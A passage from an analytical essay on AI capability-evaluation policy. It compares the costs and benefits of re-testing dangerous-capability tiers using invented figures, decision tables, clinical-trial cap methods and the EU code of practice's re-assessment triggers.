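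On ordinary programming problems, ρ can be high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80 percent of the problems, and the median ρ was 0.74. If the tier 3 tasks behaved like this, attempting each of the original 100 a second time would add the equivalent of about 15 independent runs. The standard error would fall to 0.525 instead of 0.439. Even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would lower it only to 0.498, so most of the benefit in the table depends on having new tasks.

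Repeating a test helps more when a system's results vary a lot between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how much of the variation in agents' scores reflects real differences between their configurations. The share was 39 percent with one run of each configuration and 76 percent with five. Reaching 80 percent would take about six runs, so here too most of the gain comes from the first few repeats.

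For a fixed number of runs, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends more tasks with fewer attempts at each. But new tasks cost money to write and check. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of attempts per task as √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g)), where μ_w is the variation between attempts at one task, c_p is the cost of a new task, σ_b² is the variation between tasks and c_g is the cost of a run. On their benchmark, five attempts would be best only if a new task cost about 70 to 90 times as much as a run. An expert-written test of a dangerous ability could easily cost that many times as much as a short automated run.

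### Four policies for one decision

Suppose the developer must now decide whether to clear tier 4 for training. All the numbers below are invented, apart from the standard errors taken from the example above:

- There is a 20 percent chance that tier 4 is dangerous, with the true limit at 3.5. Otherwise it is safe, with the limit at 4.5.
- Clearing a dangerous tier costs $40 million, and holding back a safe one costs $10 million.
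- Another 100 runs at one tier cost $100,000 in usage, grading and staff time. They also cause $200,000 of delay, because the review team has to check the results.
- There is a 30 percent chance that the original tests used weak elicitation at every tier, which makes the limit look 0.62 tiers higher than it is.

The developer clears tier 4 if the estimated limit is 4 or higher. For simplicity, we assume the estimate follows a normal distribution and is equally precise whether tier 4 is safe or dangerous.

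Under the routine policies, the developer re-tests either every cleared tier or only tier 3, using new tasks but the old tools. Under the triggered policy, it waits until a new test, better elicitation or an incident raises doubts. Such doubts arise in 80 percent of cases where the elicitation was weak and in 10 percent of the others. The developer then re-tests all three tiers with better tools and discards the old results.

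| Policy | Expected loss from wrong decisions | Testing and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-tests | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Every cleared tier | 2.61 | 0.90 | 3.51 |
| Only the highest cleared tier | 2.90 | 0.30 | 3.20 |
| Triggered re-tests | 3.03 | 0.28 | 3.31 |

*Millions of dollars per decision, from invented costs.*

If the original elicitation was sound, a developer that runs no re-tests makes the wrong decision 18.2 percent of the time, whether tier 4 is safe or dangerous. The expected loss is 0.182 × (0.2 × $40 million + 0.8 × $10 million), or about $2.9 million. Re-testing tier 3 lowers the error rate to 12.7 percent and the loss to about $2.0 million. Re-testing tiers 1 and 2 as well reduces errors further, but over all cases it costs $0.60 million and saves only about $0.29 million.

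If the original elicitation was weak, routine re-tests slightly raise the chance that the developer clears a dangerous tier 4. The chance rises from about 59 percent with no re-tests to 62 percent when the developer re-tests every tier with the same weak tools, because the extra runs make the developer more certain of a limit that is too high.

Only the triggered policy corrects this mistake, but it doesn't reduce sampling error. A developer can combine it with re-testing tier 3 before every decision, switching to a full re-test with better tools when a trigger occurs. The total then falls to $2.97 million, lower than under any of the four policies alone.

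### When the ranking changes

These results depend heavily on the size of the losses, the chance of weak elicitation and the cost of delay.

| Change to the assumptions | No re-tests | Every tier | Highest tier | Triggered | Highest tier plus triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.20 | 3.31 | **2.97** |
| Elicitation is never weak | 2.91 | 2.50 | **2.34** | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| Elicitation is weak half the time | 3.89 | 4.19 | 3.77 | 3.51 | **3.29** |
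| Both losses are ten times as large | 34.97 | 27.02 | 29.28 | 30.58 | **25.30** |
| Both losses are a tenth as large | **0.35** | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Re-tests cause no delay | 3.50 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 3.12 | **2.64** |

*Total cost in millions of dollars, with the lowest in each row in bold.*

If elicitation is never weak, triggers only cause false alarms, and the developer should re-test only the highest tier. If it is weak half the time, triggered re-tests are the best of the four original policies, and re-testing every tier with old tools is the worst. Weak elicitation half the time is more plausible than never, because better scaffolds and more persistence have raised old scores so much.

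Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed for bias in their pollution data. Their estimate of transport's share of pollution came from other areas, which might not match the area they cared about. As the possible bias grew, refining that estimate helped less, relative to the total uncertainty, and collecting data from the right area helped more.

If losses are below about half of their starting values, the developer should not re-test. If losses are ten times their starting values, or if re-tests cause no delay, re-testing every tier is better than re-testing only the highest. Adding triggers would then improve that policy too, and with the larger losses would lower the total to about $23.0 million. A separate team that checks results without delaying the review could therefore change which policy is best.

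The developer could also skip re-tests and add a safety margin, clearing tier 4 only if the estimated limit is at least 4.25. Under the starting assumptions, this lowers the total from $3.50 million to $3.42 million. If elicitation is weak half the time, the total falls from $3.89 million to $3.50 million, about the same as with triggered re-tests. However, when elicitation was sound, the developer holds back a safe tier 33 percent of the time instead of 18 percent. A fair estimate of a re-test's value should compare it with the best decision the developer could make without one, which may include a safety margin.

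If the loss from clearing a dangerous model is much larger than the loss from delay, the developer needs stronger evidence of safety. Kaur calculates how strong it must be from L, the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O₀, the odds before testing that the model is unsafe. To justify deployment, the test results must multiply those odds by 1/(L × O₀) or less. In the worked case, L is 4 and O₀ is 1/4, so the threshold is 1. The developer would therefore be undecided between deploying and delaying before seeing any results, which is when information is most useful.

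With L at 100 and even odds, the threshold is 0.01. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from half that rate, the developer would need 915 runs without a failure. The same comparison would need 9,204 runs at 0.1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent. Running more re-tests is realistic at 1 percent but probably not at 0.01 percent. For very rare failures, Kaur recommends evidence other than larger benchmarks, or red-teaming that distinguishes better between safe and unsafe models.

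A re-test is worth more when several decisions depend on it. Jackson and colleagues multiply a policy's benefit per person by the number of people it affects, and a developer can similarly multiply a re-test's benefit per decision by the number of decisions that depend on it. If a developer used one reference model to clear five later models, a single re-test of the reference model could correct all five decisions.

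### Caps on routine re-tests

Backfill designs cap how many patients they add. BE-BOIN's simulations stopped backfilling a dose once it had 12 patients, counting those from escalation. Zhao, Yuan and Kuo's software, *Backfill Bayesian Optimal Interval (BF-BOIN) Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, lets investigators choose the cap. A cap is a simple way to stop collecting data once they are no longer useful, but 12 has no special meaning for AI.

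A developer can calculate a cap on re-tests from its own costs. Under the starting assumptions, the first 100 extra runs at tier 3 reduce the expected loss by about $0.60 million and cost $0.30 million. The next 100 reduce it by about $0.27 million for the same price, so the developer should stop after one batch. Without the delay cost, each batch would cost $0.10 million and the second batch would be well worth buying. The cap should count new tasks rather than runs, or evaluators could use it up on repeats that add very little.

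*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed cap with a decision after each batch. Investigators look at the results so far, estimate the net benefit of the next batch, and continue only if that benefit is positive. They also count what patients gain or lose under current treatment while the trial runs.

Under their method, if even perfect information would not justify the cost, investigators can stop without estimating what a real batch would add. In the worked case, unlimited free runs at tier 3 would reduce the expected loss by about $1.5 million, so no re-test of that tier should cost more than that. Looking only one batch ahead can lead investigators to stop too early, because two batches may be worthwhile together when neither would change the decision alone.

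### Which triggers and how often?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already combines triggers with extra attention to the strongest models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), companies that sign the code must update a model's safety report when something seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. Examples include new tools, further training, more computing power during use, a serious incident involving a similar model, and major improvements in evaluation methods. These examples cover all three triggers in the worked case.

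The most capable models on the market also need an updated report at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model has not materially changed or if the company plans to release a more capable one within a month. Skipping routine repeats for unchanged models makes sense, but a developer should still re-test them when evaluation methods improve.

The code also lets a company reduce its testing of a model by relying on a safe reference model. If the reference later loses that status, the company has six months to find a new one or complete the full assessment, which is a long time if the original clearance was badly wrong.

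Scheduled re-tests are more useful for systems that keep changing. Zhang and Esposito derive an approximate best interval between evaluations, √(2c / (κq)), where c is the cost of a batch, q is how quickly the system's reliability drifts, and κ is the penalty for being uncertain about that reliability. If a batch costs four times as much, the company should test half as often. A model with fixed weights, tools and users has a q close to zero, so under this formula there is little reason to repeat the same test on a schedule.

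Deployed systems can drift quickly. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. After about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they observed around a software update. The estimate is rough and depends on a few sudden shifts, but it suggests a six-month-old result can be badly out of date when the surrounding software keeps changing.

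A change of graders can also look like a change in the system. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 over the period. When the stricter reviewer joined, the improvement almost disappeared from the raw scores. A developer should have old and new graders score some of the same transcripts before treating a lower score as a trigger.

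A re-test can be worth running even if it doesn't affect a scaling decision. *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving each evaluation a clear role, since some help developers find and fix a weakness while others can block a launch. A developer that re-tests an old model to improve its safeguards should weigh the cost against the harm those safeguards prevent, even if it learns nothing about the next tier.
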